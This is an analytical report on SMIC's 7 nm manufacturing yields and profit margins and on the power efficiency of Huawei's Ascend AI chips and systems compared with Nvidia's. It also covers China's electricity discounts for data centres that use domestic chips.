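The 910B and 910C use the same logic die, according to Zafar, but the reported yields are 50% for the 910B and 20% or 40% for the 910C. The yields could differ because they were measured at different stages. Suppose half of the dies pass at wafer test and, as Epoch AI assumes, 80% of packages survive assembly. If the factory packaged only the dies that passed, 40% of all dies would end up in working 910Cs. If it paired dies without testing them first, only a quarter of the pairs would contain two good dies, and 20% of the packages would work. All three reported yields can therefore come from the same wafers. A manufacturer short of memory would be unlikely to package untested dies, but a test run might include some.

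Die harvesting could have the same effect. In the earlier example of a 910B die with 25 cores, accepting one faulty core nearly doubled the share of saleable dies. A change in the product's specification could therefore raise the reported yield sharply without any change in SMIC's manufacturing. Tom's Hardware similarly thought the Chosun Biz figure might mean that 20% of dies were perfect and many of the rest were usable at lower performance.

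TSMC's dies make the Financial Times figure of 40% especially hard to interpret, because laboratories found them in the 910Cs they opened. If Huawei's "production line" handled dies from both foundries, 40% could be an average of the two foundries' yields. For example, yields of 20% at SMIC and 55% at TSMC would average 40% if about 57% of the dies came from TSMC.

In the same report, Tsai and Li's sources said that Huawei made 200,000 910Bs and no 910Cs in 2024, well below the 507,000 Ascend chips that Patel and colleagues estimate it shipped that year. The sources may have counted only chips with SMIC dies, in which case their 40% would measure SMIC's process. Or they may have known less about Huawei's production than they seemed to.

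These explanations fit Cambricon's 20% yield less well. Its chips might have a lower yield than Huawei's because they are larger, but size alone doesn't explain the gap. A 40% yield for the 910C implies a D0 of 0.14, and at that defect density a die would have to measure about 1,170 mm² to yield 20%. The largest die a scanner can print is about 850 mm², which would yield 31%. Tom's Hardware notes that a die can also fail by missing its speed or voltage target. If about a third of Cambricon's defect-free dies failed this way, the yield at that size would be 20%. Otherwise, SMIC's process was worse in late 2025 than the Financial Times figure implies.

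### Can Huawei afford a low yield?

Tom's Hardware doubted the 20% figure because it would make the 910B financially unreasonable to produce. Reuters reported that an advanced chip needs a 70% yield to be commercially viable, but Tsai and Li report that the Ascend line became profitable at a 40% yield.

A rough cost estimate suggests that Huawei can tolerate yields far below 70%. It reportedly paid about $500 million for 2.9 million TSMC dies, or about $170 each. If SMIC charges 50% more per wafer and a third as many dies work, each working die costs 4.5 times as much, or about $775, and the pair in a 910C costs about $1,550. Morgan Stanley puts the price of a 910C at RMB110,000, about $15,000, according to Zafar. The logic dies would then make up about a tenth of the price, or a fifth if only half of the TSMC dies worked. Huawei's customers also have few alternatives.

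The RMB110,000 that Zafar describes as Huawei's cost is more likely a selling price. The article puts SMIC's 2025 AI chip revenue at RMB58.5 million. At 78 dies per wafer, a 30% yield and RMB50,000 per 910B, fifty wafers would bring in that much, so the correct unit must be billions. But RMB58.5 billion is about $8 billion, close to SMIC's entire revenue for the year, so the bank was probably estimating sales of finished chips.

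The 70% threshold makes more sense for a designer that has competitors and can choose its foundry than for Huawei. Profitability at a 40% yield is therefore believable, and so is production at 20%, though neither is evidence of the actual yield. Low yield still limits how many working chips Huawei gets when wafers are scarce.

### Have yields risen since early 2025?

Sceptics can point to the two later yield figures for N+2. Morgan Stanley's 30% for the end of 2025 is below the 40% reported that February, and Bloomberg's figure for Cambricon is lower still. Morgan Stanley had also cut its forecast of AI chip revenue for the year by 60%. For N+3, sceptics can cite TechInsights' doubts about large dies.

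The consultant Sam Wang has also modelled yields for three Huawei chips. LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* reports that his estimates fall from 46% for a phone processor to 25% for a large AI accelerator on a 7 nm-class process, and from 36% to 15% on a 5 nm-class process. The estimates depend on which losses he assumed grow with die size. If the phone chip measures 137 mm² and the accelerator 665 mm², a Poisson model that gives 46% for the phone chip gives only 2% for the accelerator. To get 25%, he must have assumed either that defects are heavily clustered or that nearly half of all dies fail for reasons unrelated to size.

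One reason to expect improvement is that factories normally raise their yields with experience. If phone-die losses kept falling by 4% a month after February 2025, N+2 would now yield about 70% on a 665 mm² die. If the yield was instead 20% in November 2024, as Reuters reported, and losses fell half as fast, it would now be about 40%. Morgan Stanley also expects substantial improvement, forecasting a yield of 70% by 2027. SMIC has kept N+2 in production throughout, so its engineers have had the chance to fix recurring faults.

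N+2 probably now yields at least 40% on a 910B-sized die. The main evidence against this is Cambricon's reported 20% yield, but a new customer's largest die is a hard test of the process, and the report gives neither the die's area nor the date of the measurement. A much more precise estimate would need newer data. What SMIC has learned on N+2 carries over only partly to the more difficult N+3, so even a good N+2 yield today would not show that the Ascend 950 yields well.

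### SMIC's own account of a yield problem

SMIC made its clearest public statement about yield in May 2025, when its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts that an incident had "affected the process accuracy and yield of our products" (Gao and Yeo, *China's top chipmaker SMIC plunges after projecting lower sales*). According to GMT8 Press' *SMIC International* (2025), the incident happened during annual maintenance. SMIC had also installed a lot of new equipment that quarter, and found during testing that some machines needed improvement. Zhao expected the effects to last another four to five months.

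The statement is useful because a company has little reason to invent a yield problem. It also supports the argument that new equipment can add defects. However, SMIC did not name the toolmakers, factories or processes involved, so the problem may have had nothing to do with AI chips. Dolphin Research's *SMIC (Minutes): Mobile phone and other expectations revised downward* (2025) reports that management called it a one-time event.

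In the first quarter of 2025, SMIC shipped about 15% more wafers than in the previous quarter, but its revenue rose only 1.8%, against a forecast of 6% to 8%. Revenue per wafer fell by about 11%. Part of the drop came from a larger share of older, smaller wafers, but management blamed production problems for lower prices. SMIC therefore seems to bear part of the cost when yields fall, perhaps by giving customers discounts.

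Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.5%, because SMIC used more of its capacity and so spread its fixed costs over more wafers. The yield problem was serious enough for management to announce, but it was not visible in the margin alone.

### The low margin at the end of 2025

SMIC's gross margin fell to 19.2% in the fourth quarter of 2025, while TSMC reported about 62%. TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026) notes that SMIC blamed the fall on higher depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on buildings and machines, while Chinese financial media gave more weight to low yields at 7 nm.

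Dolphin Research's *SMIC* (2026) takes the second view, but its own figures support SMIC's view. It calculates costs per wafer, converting 300 mm wafers into 200 mm equivalents. The cost per wafer rose by $56 in the quarter, and depreciation accounted for $47 of that. The remaining $9 includes the cost of making more 300 mm wafers as well as any effect of yield. The margin would have been about 20.1% without the $9 increase, and about 23.9% without the $47 increase in depreciation.

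A persistently poor yield could still lower SMIC's margin every quarter without explaining why it fell in this one. Comparing the margin with TSMC's does not measure that effect, because TSMC earns most of its revenue from advanced chips that few others can make, while much of SMIC's comes from older products with many suppliers. SMIC is also building factories quickly relative to its size, which adds to its depreciation. Even with no depreciation that quarter, its margin would have been about 56%, still below TSMC's.

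Subsidies have a larger effect further down the accounts, on operating expenses. Dolphin Research lists $398 million of spending on research, administration and marketing in the quarter but puts total operating expenses at $180 million, partly because of higher government subsidies. Subsidies and other income therefore offset about $218 million of that spending, equal to more than two-thirds of SMIC's operating profit. The subsidies let SMIC keep running and improving a low-yield process that a foundry without state support might abandon.

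### Record revenue in 2026

SMIC's results improved sharply during 2026. *26Q1 营收稳增达预期，指引 26Q2 收入与毛利率指引继续上行* (2026), a Chinese broker's note, attributes the first-quarter rise in margin to higher prices and a better product mix. *China’s SMIC, Hua Hong Post Triple-Digit Profit Gains for Second Quarter* (Zhang, 2026) links the second-quarter profits to AI demand and a tight supply of older processes. Utilisation in the table is the share of capacity that SMIC used.

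| Quarter | Revenue | Gross margin | Utilisation | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $2.25 billion | 22.5% | 89.6% | $188 million |
| Q4 2025 | $2.49 billion | 19.2% | 95.7% | $173 million |
| Q1 2026 | $2.51 billion | 20.1% | 93.1% | $197 million |
| Q2 2026 | $3.01 billion | 25.3% | 93.7% | $479 million |
| Q3 2026 | $3.19 billion | 29.9% | 97.3% | $428 million |

SMIC's third-quarter revenue was a record, but its net profit was lower than in the second quarter. 凤凰网财经's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) attributes the fall to SMIC's stakes in other companies, including investment funds, which went from a gain of $194 million to a loss of $23 million. Operating profit rose by a third, so net profit is an especially poor guide to how SMIC's factories are performing.

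According to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), Zhao credited the revenue to chips that support AI systems, such as specialty memory, controllers and power-management (BCD) chips, rather than to AI processors. Foundries generally make such supporting chips on older processes.

He attributed the margin to rush orders rather than better yields, according to 第一财经's *AI拉动中芯、华虹业绩，四季度量价齐升趋势有望延续* (2026). The orders had led SMIC to start fewer engineering wafers, which it uses for research and development. Selling the freed capacity raised utilisation and spread fixed costs more thinly. Starting fewer engineering wafers may also slow future gains in yield, because engineers use them to test improvements.

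Extending Dolphin Research's method to the third quarter of 2026 gives a gross profit per wafer of about $314, up from $190 at the end of 2025. Half of the increase came from higher revenue per wafer and half from lower costs. Nearly all the saving was in depreciation, which fell from $368 to about $312 per wafer because SMIC sold 21% more wafers. Higher yields could explain very little of the fall in costs, but they might have contributed to the higher revenue.

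Whether a better yield raises SMIC's gross margin depends on how the company charges for its advanced chips. Foundries usually sell whole wafers, so the customer bears the cost of dies that fail. If Huawei buys on those terms, a better yield gives it more chips but leaves SMIC's margin unchanged. If SMIC is paid only for working dies, yield can greatly affect its margin. Suppose advanced chips brought in a fifth of SMIC's revenue at the end of 2025, and their yield then doubled at a fixed price per die. With everything else unchanged, gross margin would have risen from 19.2% to about 33%. The actual rise, to 29.9%, is large enough to include a big improvement in yield.

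But the gross margin of Hua Hong, which makes mostly mature chips, rose by 7.6 percentage points over the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to SMIC's rise of 7.9. Part of Hua Hong's increase may come from absorbing Huali, but it also raised prices by an average of 10% to 15% in 2026. A strong market could therefore have produced most of SMIC's gain without any progress at 7 nm.

SMIC could settle much of this by publishing its revenue and costs for each process, but it has not published even the revenue split by process since early 2022. It forecasts a gross margin of 26% to 28% for the fourth quarter of 2026 because it expects slightly lower utilisation and higher depreciation and material costs. Neither the earlier rise to 29.9% nor a fall to the forecast level would be evidence of a change in yields.

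## Why Ascend chips use more power, and by how much

The gap in efficiency is easier to measure than SMIC's yield, because Huawei and Nvidia publish speed and power ratings for some of their AI chips. By those ratings, a card with Huawei's Ascend 950 uses about 10% more energy per 16-bit operation than Nvidia's A100 from 2020, and two and a half to three times as much as the B300 from 2025. It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from SMIC's process, because a chip's design and clock speed also affect its power use.

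### Where a chip's power goes

A wire in a chip holds a small electric charge when it carries a 1 and none when it carries a 0, so the chip uses energy whenever it charges a wire. Some current also leaks through transistors that are off. The total power is

P = α·C·V²·f + V·I

V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. C is the capacitance, or how much charge the circuits hold per volt, and α is the share of that capacitance that the chip charges in an average clock cycle. I is the leakage current.

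Newer processes save power mainly by reducing capacitance (C), because smaller transistors and shorter wires hold less charge. They can also allow a lower voltage, but Ahmad and Wagner note that voltage stopped falling in step with transistor size in the mid-2000s.

Designers can't lower the voltage without also slowing the clock, because each transistor then passes less current and takes longer to charge the next wire. Every process has a curve that relates voltage to the highest clock speed it allows. According to Ahmad and Wagner, TSMC's newer N4 and N3P processes have better curves than SMIC's N+3.

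A chip's power use rises faster than its voltage. Suppose a hypothetical chip uses 500 W at 0.75 V, with 400 W from switching and 100 W from leakage. If another process needs 0.80 V to reach the same clock speed, switching power rises to 455 W and leakage to at least 107 W, so 7% more voltage results in at least 12% more power. At 0.85 V, the chip would use at least 25% more power than at 0.75 V.

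N+3's two-fin transistors and narrow wires slow its circuits, so its chips tend to need a higher voltage. A foundry can speed up transistors by making them turn on at a lower voltage, but lowering that voltage by 0.1 volts increases leakage at least tenfold.

Moving data also takes power. The Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory, can move 4 TB per second to and from its memory. At an illustrative 5 picojoules per bit, moving data at that rate would use 160 W.

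### How uneven dies waste power

Dies from the same wafer need slightly different voltages to reach the same speed, because their fins and wires differ in size. If the manufacturer sets one voltage for the whole product, it has to be high enough for the slow dies, so the fast ones waste power.

Poor process control either raises power use or lowers parametric yield. Suppose dies need 0.75 V on average to run fast enough, with a standard deviation of 15 mV on a well-controlled process and 30 mV on a poorly controlled one. To make 98% of dies fast enough, the manufacturer has to supply about 0.78 V in the first case and 0.81 V in the second, so every chip from the poorly controlled process uses about 8% more switching power. The manufacturer could keep the voltage at 0.78 V, but it would have to reject 16% of the dies as too slow instead of 2%.

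Testing each die and giving it its own voltage recovers some of this loss. But if all the cores on a die share a supply, they must all run at the voltage the slowest core needs. On a die with 25 cores, that is typically about two standard deviations above the average core's voltage. If the standard deviation is 20 millivolts instead of 10, the whole die needs about 20 millivolts more, which adds about 5% to its switching power. Switching off the slowest core can therefore save power, as well as salvage a die that would otherwise be rejected.

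The supply voltage also has to make up for the voltage lost in the chip's power wires when the chip is busy. In the lowest wiring layer of N+3, Ahmad and Wagner measured power wires 55 nm wide, more than twice the width of the signal wires beside them. The extra width reduces the voltage loss but takes up space.

Nobody outside SMIC and its customers knows how much its dies vary, though N+3's very thin fins make a wide spread plausible. These examples suggest that uneven dies raise power use by several percent, or perhaps 10% to 20% if several kinds of variation add up. This unevenness alone could not make a chip use three times as much power as its rival.

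### Trading silicon for efficiency

A designer can save power by using more cores and running each more slowly. Suppose a chip's cores use 400 W for switching and 80 W for leakage at 0.85 V. With 50% more cores, each could run at two-thirds of the clock speed for the same total output. If the slower clock allowed 0.70 V, switching power would fall to 271 W and leakage would rise to about 99 W, because more transistors would be leaking. Total power would fall from 480 W to 370 W, or 23%.

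The extra cores take up silicon, which is expensive when yields are low. If the cores fill half of a 400 mm² die, adding 50% more cores enlarges the die to 500 mm². At 0.26 defects per cm², the density implied by Epoch AI's assumption about SMIC, the Poisson model gives 30 good dies per wafer instead of 51, a loss of about 40%. At the 0.09 defects per cm² that TSMC reached at 7 nm, the loss would be 29%.

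A company with too few good dies therefore has a reason to run each one at a higher clock speed, even though this uses more electricity. Huawei may have done this with the 910B, which CSET found had a higher clock speed but fewer active cores than the first Ascend 910. In that case, SMIC's low yield would make Huawei's chips less efficient even if SMIC's transistors were as good as TSMC's.

Nvidia graphics processors of the same generation can differ considerably in efficiency. *Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* (2026) compares ten Nvidia processors on software that selects particle collisions for the LHCb experiment at CERN. The fastest, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, drew 481 W and processed 476 collisions per joule. The smaller RTX PRO 4000 Blackwell processed 581 per joule, or 22% more.

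### Performance per watt on paper

The energy an operation takes depends on the length of the numbers, so the table compares all the chips on 16-bit arithmetic. It uses the figures for dense matrices, not the doubled figures that Nvidia also quotes for matrices that are half zeros. A teraflop is a trillion operations per second.

| Chip | Logic process | 16-bit teraflops | Rated power | Teraflops per watt |
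|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 (2019) | TSMC N7+ | 250–320 | 310 W | 0.8–1.0 |
| Ascend 910B | TSMC 7 nm or SMIC N+2 | 375–390 | no firm figure | – |
| Ascend 910C | TSMC 7 nm or SMIC N+2 | 750–780 | no firm figure | – |
| Ascend 950PR (Atlas 350 card) | SMIC N+3 | 425 | up to 600 W | 0.71 |
| Ascend 950DT | SMIC N+3 | 425–547 | no firm figure | – |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | TSMC N7 | 312 | 400 W | 0.78 |
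| Nvidia H100 (2022) | TSMC 4N | 989 | 700 W | 1.41 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | TSMC 4NP | 2,250–2,500 | 1,100–1,400 W | 1.8–2.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | TSMC N3P | no comparable figure | no comparable figure | – |

The figures for the Ascend 950 come from Lockwood's notes on the Ascend line, which draw on Huawei's white paper and product pages. TechInsights reports Huawei's rating of 310 W for the first Ascend 910, but Huawei sold that chip at several speeds, so its efficiency is a range. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates the lower power figure for the B300 from a system with several chips, and its comparison with Intel and AMD processors implies about 1,100 W. Nvidia allows the B300 up to 1,400 W in its liquid-cooled racks.

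The A100 is a useful control because TSMC made it on a 7 nm process. Huawei's Atlas 350 uses about 10% more power than the A100 for the same 16-bit arithmetic, because of both SMIC's process and Huawei's design. The A100 uses 2.3 to 2.6 times as much power as the B300 for the same arithmetic, because of Nvidia's newer designs and TSMC's newer processes.

A 10% difference is too small to show that SMIC's process is worse than TSMC's, because chips made on TSMC's own 7 nm processes differ by more than that in arithmetic per watt. The first Ascend 910 may do up to a third more arithmetic per watt than the A100. Tesla's D1, another TSMC 7 nm chip, reaches 0.9 teraflops per watt, based on the 362 teraflops and 400 W given in lecture slides by ZOMI, but it does not have to power high-bandwidth memory in its package.

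The comparison with the A100 may also make SMIC's process look better than it is, because the 950 is about six years newer and Huawei has had time to improve its design. Between the H100 and the B300, Nvidia improved 16-bit efficiency by roughly 30% to 45% on closely related TSMC processes, so most of that gain probably came from design. If Huawei had improved on the A100's efficiency by the same amount through design, a 950 made on TSMC's 7 nm process would reach 1.0 to 1.1 teraflops per watt. The actual 950 would then use about 40% to 60% more power than the TSMC version. This is a rough estimate, and some of the extra power could come from Huawei's choice of clock speed.

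Even this larger penalty is smaller than the gap between the A100 and the B300, so Huawei probably loses more efficiency from lacking Nvidia's newer processes and designs than from SMIC's 7 nm process being worse than TSMC's.

The gap is wider in 4-bit arithmetic, which many companies now use to run finished models. The Atlas 350 reaches 1,561 teraflops in this format, or 2.6 per watt. The B300 peaks at 13,500, according to Epoch AI, or about 12 per watt at 1,100 W. The gap widens because Nvidia chose to use more of the B300's transistors for 4-bit circuits. The B300 is about six times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, while the 950 is four times as fast.

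These ratios can be misleading, as Nvidia's H20 shows. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, basing it on the same design and TSMC process as the H100 but reducing its arithmetic speed to comply with the export controls. The H20 is rated at 148 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic. TrendForce relays a report that the Atlas 350 uses about 1.5 times as much power as the H20, which implies about 400 W for the H20. On paper, the Atlas 350 is therefore almost twice as efficient.

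The available efficiency figure for Rubin is Nvidia's claim, quoted by Epoch AI, that it delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, the generation that includes the B300. The claim probably refers to output on a particular workload. It can't refer to peak speed in the same format, because Nvidia rates Rubin at about 35 petaflops in 4-bit training arithmetic, which is only 2.6 times the B300's speed. Rubin would have to use less than half the B300's power to reach a 5.4-fold gain.

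Del Sozzo and colleagues found that from the mid-2000s to 2025, the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's chips doubled every 1.43 years while their power doubled only about every 15 years. This implies that 16-bit efficiency doubled roughly every 1.6 years. At that rate, the B300 would be about nine times as efficient as the A100. The actual gain of 2.3 to 2.6 times suggests that progress at a fixed number format has slowed. The long-run trend includes a one-time gain from tensor cores, special circuits for multiplying matrices that Nvidia introduced in 2017.

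The white paper figures also help settle whether Huawei uses partly defective dies in the Atlas 350. The card uses 28 of the 36 cores for matrix arithmetic in the full 950 design. Lockwood lists versions of the 950DT with 36, 32 and 28 cores, and all of them work out at 15.2 teraflops per core, the same as the card. The card is therefore slower than the full design because it has fewer active cores, not because it runs at a lower clock speed.

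### CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's rack

The best-known measure of Huawei's power disadvantage is a comparison of two whole systems, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs so that they can work on one model together. The chips fill 12 racks, and four more racks hold the network switches. The NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack. Each 910C is about a third as fast as a Blackwell chip, but Huawei uses more than five times as many chips.

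Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the figures that SemiAnalysis published in April 2025:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 1.7 |
| Memory | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Total power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per petaflop | 1.86 kW | 0.81 kW | 2.3 |
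| Power per TB/s of memory bandwidth | 455 W | 252 W | 1.8 |

These power figures are estimates. Patel and colleagues now estimate that Huawei's system uses 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's, and 2.5 times as much per operation. SemiAnalysis earlier estimated that Nvidia's rack uses 123.6 kW, which would raise the ratio per operation to 2.7. All the estimates of this ratio fall between 2.3 and 2.7.

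Part of the difference comes from the network. Nvidia links the chips in its rack with copper cables, which use little power but work only over short distances. Huawei's system is spread over 16 racks and uses 6,912 optical transceivers, modules that convert electrical signals to light and back. According to *Can Huawei’s CloudMatrix 384 Outpace Nvidia’s GB200?* by Architects' Tech Alliance, 5,376 of them connect the 384 chips to each other, 1,536 connect to other systems, and each uses about 6.5 W. Together they use about 45 kW, or 8% of the system's total. The 6.5 W figure is uncertain because the article summarizes other material and Tom's Hardware lists the modules at twice the data rate, but even at 13 W each they would account for only 16%.

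Without the optical modules, Huawei's system would still use 2.1 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's. The rest of the gap comes from the AI chips and the equipment around them, such as ordinary processors, network switches, fans and power supplies. Huawei's system includes 192 of its Kunpeng processors.

To make a rough split, we have to assume how much power a 910C uses. SemiAnalysis estimates that an H100 uses 700 W and that the rest of its server adds about 575 W per chip, so the AI chips use 55% of the server's power. If 910Cs use the same share of CloudMatrix's power, excluding the optical modules, each one uses about 740 W. Nvidia rates the Blackwell chips in its rack at up to 1,200 W each.

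| Power per petaflop | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.94 kW | 0.48 kW | 44% |
| Optical modules | 0.15 kW | in the row below | 14% |
| Everything else | 0.77 kW | 0.33 kW | 42% |

The chips would account for about a quarter of the gap if the 910C used 600 W, and almost two-thirds if it used 900 W. The other equipment contributes in either case, and some of it is needed because the chips are weaker. A system that needs five times as many chips also needs more boards, switches and links. Patel and colleagues note that Nvidia designed an optical system for 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production, because it was too expensive, was too unreliable and used too much power.

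This comparison is weak evidence about SMIC because both systems contain mainly TSMC logic, Huawei's made on a 7 nm process and Nvidia's on a newer one. The figure of 2.3 is mostly the result of Huawei losing access to TSMC's later processes and building a larger network. A CloudMatrix made entirely with SMIC dies could use more power.

### Huawei's systems before and after the move to SMIC

Huawei's product ratings allow a more direct comparison because they cover systems built with the first Ascend 910, made by TSMC, and the 950DT, made by SMIC. Huawei's *Atlas 800 Training Server* gives the power of an early eight-chip server, and Huawei (2021) lists its speed. Speeds for the early cabinet assume the fastest version of the 910.

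| System | AI chips | 16-bit petaflops | Power | Teraflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 800 server | 8 × Ascend 910 | 2.56 | up to 5.6 kW | 0.46 |
| Atlas 900 PoD cabinet | 64 × Ascend 910 | 20.5 | up to 43 kW | 0.48 |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 × Ascend 910C | 300 | 559 kW (estimate) | 0.54 |
| Atlas 650E server | 8 × Ascend 950DT | 3.40 | up to 14.5 kW | 0.23 |
| Atlas 950 cabinet | 64 × Ascend 950DT | 31.1 | about 100 kW | 0.31 |
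| Nvidia H100 server | 8 × H100 | 7.9 | 10.2 kW (estimate) | 0.78 |

By these ratings, Huawei's newest cabinet uses about 50% more power per 16-bit operation than the one it built with TSMC chips years earlier, and about 70% more than CloudMatrix. These figures may understate the newest cabinet's power use. Lockwood's notes show that a full Atlas 950 installation has 32 communications cabinets as well as 128 compute cabinets, while the CloudMatrix estimate already includes the switches.

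Some of the extra power goes to other improvements. Huawei rates the 950DT's links to other chips at 1.68 TB per second, whereas the first 910 relied on much slower Ethernet to connect servers. Memory bandwidth matters more than arithmetic speed when a model is generating its answer, and the new cabinet uses about 390 W for each TB per second of bandwidth, compared with 455 W for CloudMatrix. The 950DT also supports number formats that the 910C lacks, and the new cabinet delivers 1.14 teraflops per watt for software that can use 4-bit arithmetic.

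The new power ratings may also overstate what the machines normally use. The Atlas 650E has six 3 kW power supplies, one of them a spare, so its 14.5 kW maximum is close to the 15 kW that the other five can deliver. Eight chips drawing 600 W each, like the Atlas 350, would use only a third of that maximum. Either the 950DT uses much more power than the 950PR, or Huawei left generous headroom in the rating. The older server's rating is just as close to the capacity of its supplies, so both ratings may include headroom.

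These ratings are consistent with a loss of efficiency when Huawei moved from TSMC to SMIC, and they are stronger evidence for it than the CloudMatrix comparison. But the loss can't be calculated from them, because the memory and links are faster, the processors are newer and the headroom is uncertain. A measurement of one 950DT at full load would be more useful.

### Tokens per joule

Peak ratings show how much arithmetic a chip could do, but users care about how much useful output they get for the electricity. For a language model, the natural measure is tokens per joule, where a token is a word or part of a word. Published tests of Ascend chips mostly report speed, so estimating energy per token also requires power figures from other sources.

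The most detailed speed test comes from Huawei and SiliconFlow, which runs AI models for customers. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, ran DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, using 8-bit arithmetic. Each 910C processed 6,688 tokens of input per second, or generated 1,943 tokens of output per second with less than 50 milliseconds between tokens for each user. With the limit lowered to 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens per second.

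CloudMatrix uses an estimated 1,456 W per chip, including the network. At that power, it reads about 4.6 tokens per joule or writes about 1.3. Under the stricter time limit, it writes only about 0.4 tokens per joule, though the real figure may be slightly higher because chips use less power when they do less work.

Zuo and colleagues report that their CloudMatrix system produced more tokens per unit of peak speed than Nvidia's H100 and H800 did in published results. SemiAnalysis estimates that a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 MW, or 1,500 W per chip. At that power, the H100 has about 28% more peak 8-bit speed per watt than the 910C in CloudMatrix. If the H100 produces fewer tokens per unit of peak speed, its lead in tokens per joule must be smaller than 28%.

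This gap is surprisingly small for a chip made on an older process, but Huawei's engineers had tuned the software for one model on their own hardware. Other teams produced the H100 and H800 results under different conditions. The gap with Nvidia's Blackwell chips is larger. By the SemiAnalysis estimates, Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack has about 2.4 times as much peak 8-bit speed per watt as CloudMatrix, so it would produce 2.4 times as many tokens per joule if both systems reached the same share of their peak speed.

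Less carefully tuned software would make the Ascend less efficient, because leakage, memory and optical links use power even when the cores are waiting for data. If these fixed loads make up 40% of a system's power at full speed, a system running at half speed uses 40% more energy per token. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend, notes that the Ascend version of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, is a separate codebase with only some of the Nvidia version's features. A customer whose model depends on a missing feature could therefore use much more energy per token than Huawei's test implies, even on identical chips.

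## Ascend chips in working data centres

Chinese companies that switched from Nvidia to domestic chips in 2025 soon had higher electricity bills. That November, the Financial Times reported that Chinese AI chips use 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same work, such as processing one token with a language model. The figure differs between summaries of the report. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* describes a 30% to 50% rise in power use, while Wccftech describes the chips as 30% to 50% less efficient, which would raise power use by 43% to 100%.

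Neither figure reflects the Atlas 350's advantage over the H20 on paper, because the Atlas 350 was not yet on sale and data centres were comparing the H20 with older Chinese chips. Nvidia also kept the H20's fast memory when it reduced the chip's arithmetic speed, and fast memory helps it generate text.

### Discounts for using Chinese chips

Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips in September 2025, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025). Several technology groups then complained to regulators about the running costs of domestic chips, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025). Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia responded by cutting large data centres' electricity bills by up to half. Data centres that use foreign chips do not qualify, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *China, subsidies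 to reduce bills for those not using Nvidia Ai chips*.

Tom's Hardware reports a discounted price of about 0.4 yuan, or 5.6 US cents, per kilowatt-hour (kWh). If that is half the normal price, power would normally cost about 11 cents, which seems high for provinces known for cheap power. Fortune (2026) says electricity can cost as little as five cents in Gansu and neighbouring Ningxia. Many data centres may therefore have received much less than half off, or the lowest prices may already include a discount.

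Little has appeared since then about how much the provinces have paid or whether they still offer the discounts. News in 2026 has focused more on putting data centres next to power stations. In June, China's five-year energy plan covered AI's electricity demand for the first time, according to DIGITIMES's *China makes AI power a national priority in new five-year energy plan* (2026). Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026) describes a solar farm in Ningxia that supplies data centres directly, with a 1.5 GW wind farm under construction to help at night. In August the energy company Envision opened an AI campus with a planned capacity of 2 GW in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Sites like these could have cheap power even if the discounts ended.

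### What the extra electricity costs

Huawei rates a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DTs at about 100 kW, or 1.6 kW per chip including the cabinet's other equipment. The example below uses 2.2 kW for Nvidia's B300, slightly more than the 2 kW per chip that SemiAnalysis estimates for the earlier GB200 rack. The 950DT has no authoritative price, but Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for it and roughly $40,000 for the B300.

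How many Ascends equal one B300 depends on the work. A B300 has twice the memory bandwidth of a 950DT, so it matches two of them at generating text. It has about five times the 16-bit speed, so it matches about five when arithmetic is the limit, as it often is in training. The table gives the cost of electricity for a year at full power, at the discounted Chinese price and at an assumed 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industry pays.

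| | Chip cost | Power | Yearly electricity at 5.6 cents | Yearly electricity at 9 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Ascend 950DT | $20,000 | 1.6 kW | $785 | $1,260 |
| Half a B300 (equal memory bandwidth) | $20,000 | 1.1 kW | $540 | $865 |
| A fifth of a B300 (equal 16-bit speed) | $8,000 | 0.44 kW | $215 | $345 |

The 950DT costs $5,000 a year when its price is spread over four years, and electricity at the discounted price adds 16%. For generating text, the Ascend's extra electricity costs $245 a year, about 5% of the chip's yearly cost. For arithmetic, the extra electricity costs $570 a year, while the extra spending on chips is $3,000. The Ascend's price is therefore a much bigger disadvantage than its electricity cost.

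Paying 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 9 offsets an efficiency gap of up to 1.6 times, which is more than the 30% to 50% increase in power use. In the table, the Ascend costs $785 a year to run in China, while half a B300, which matches it at generating text, costs $865 in the United States. The lower price does not offset the gap in arithmetic, where the Ascend uses more than three times as much power.

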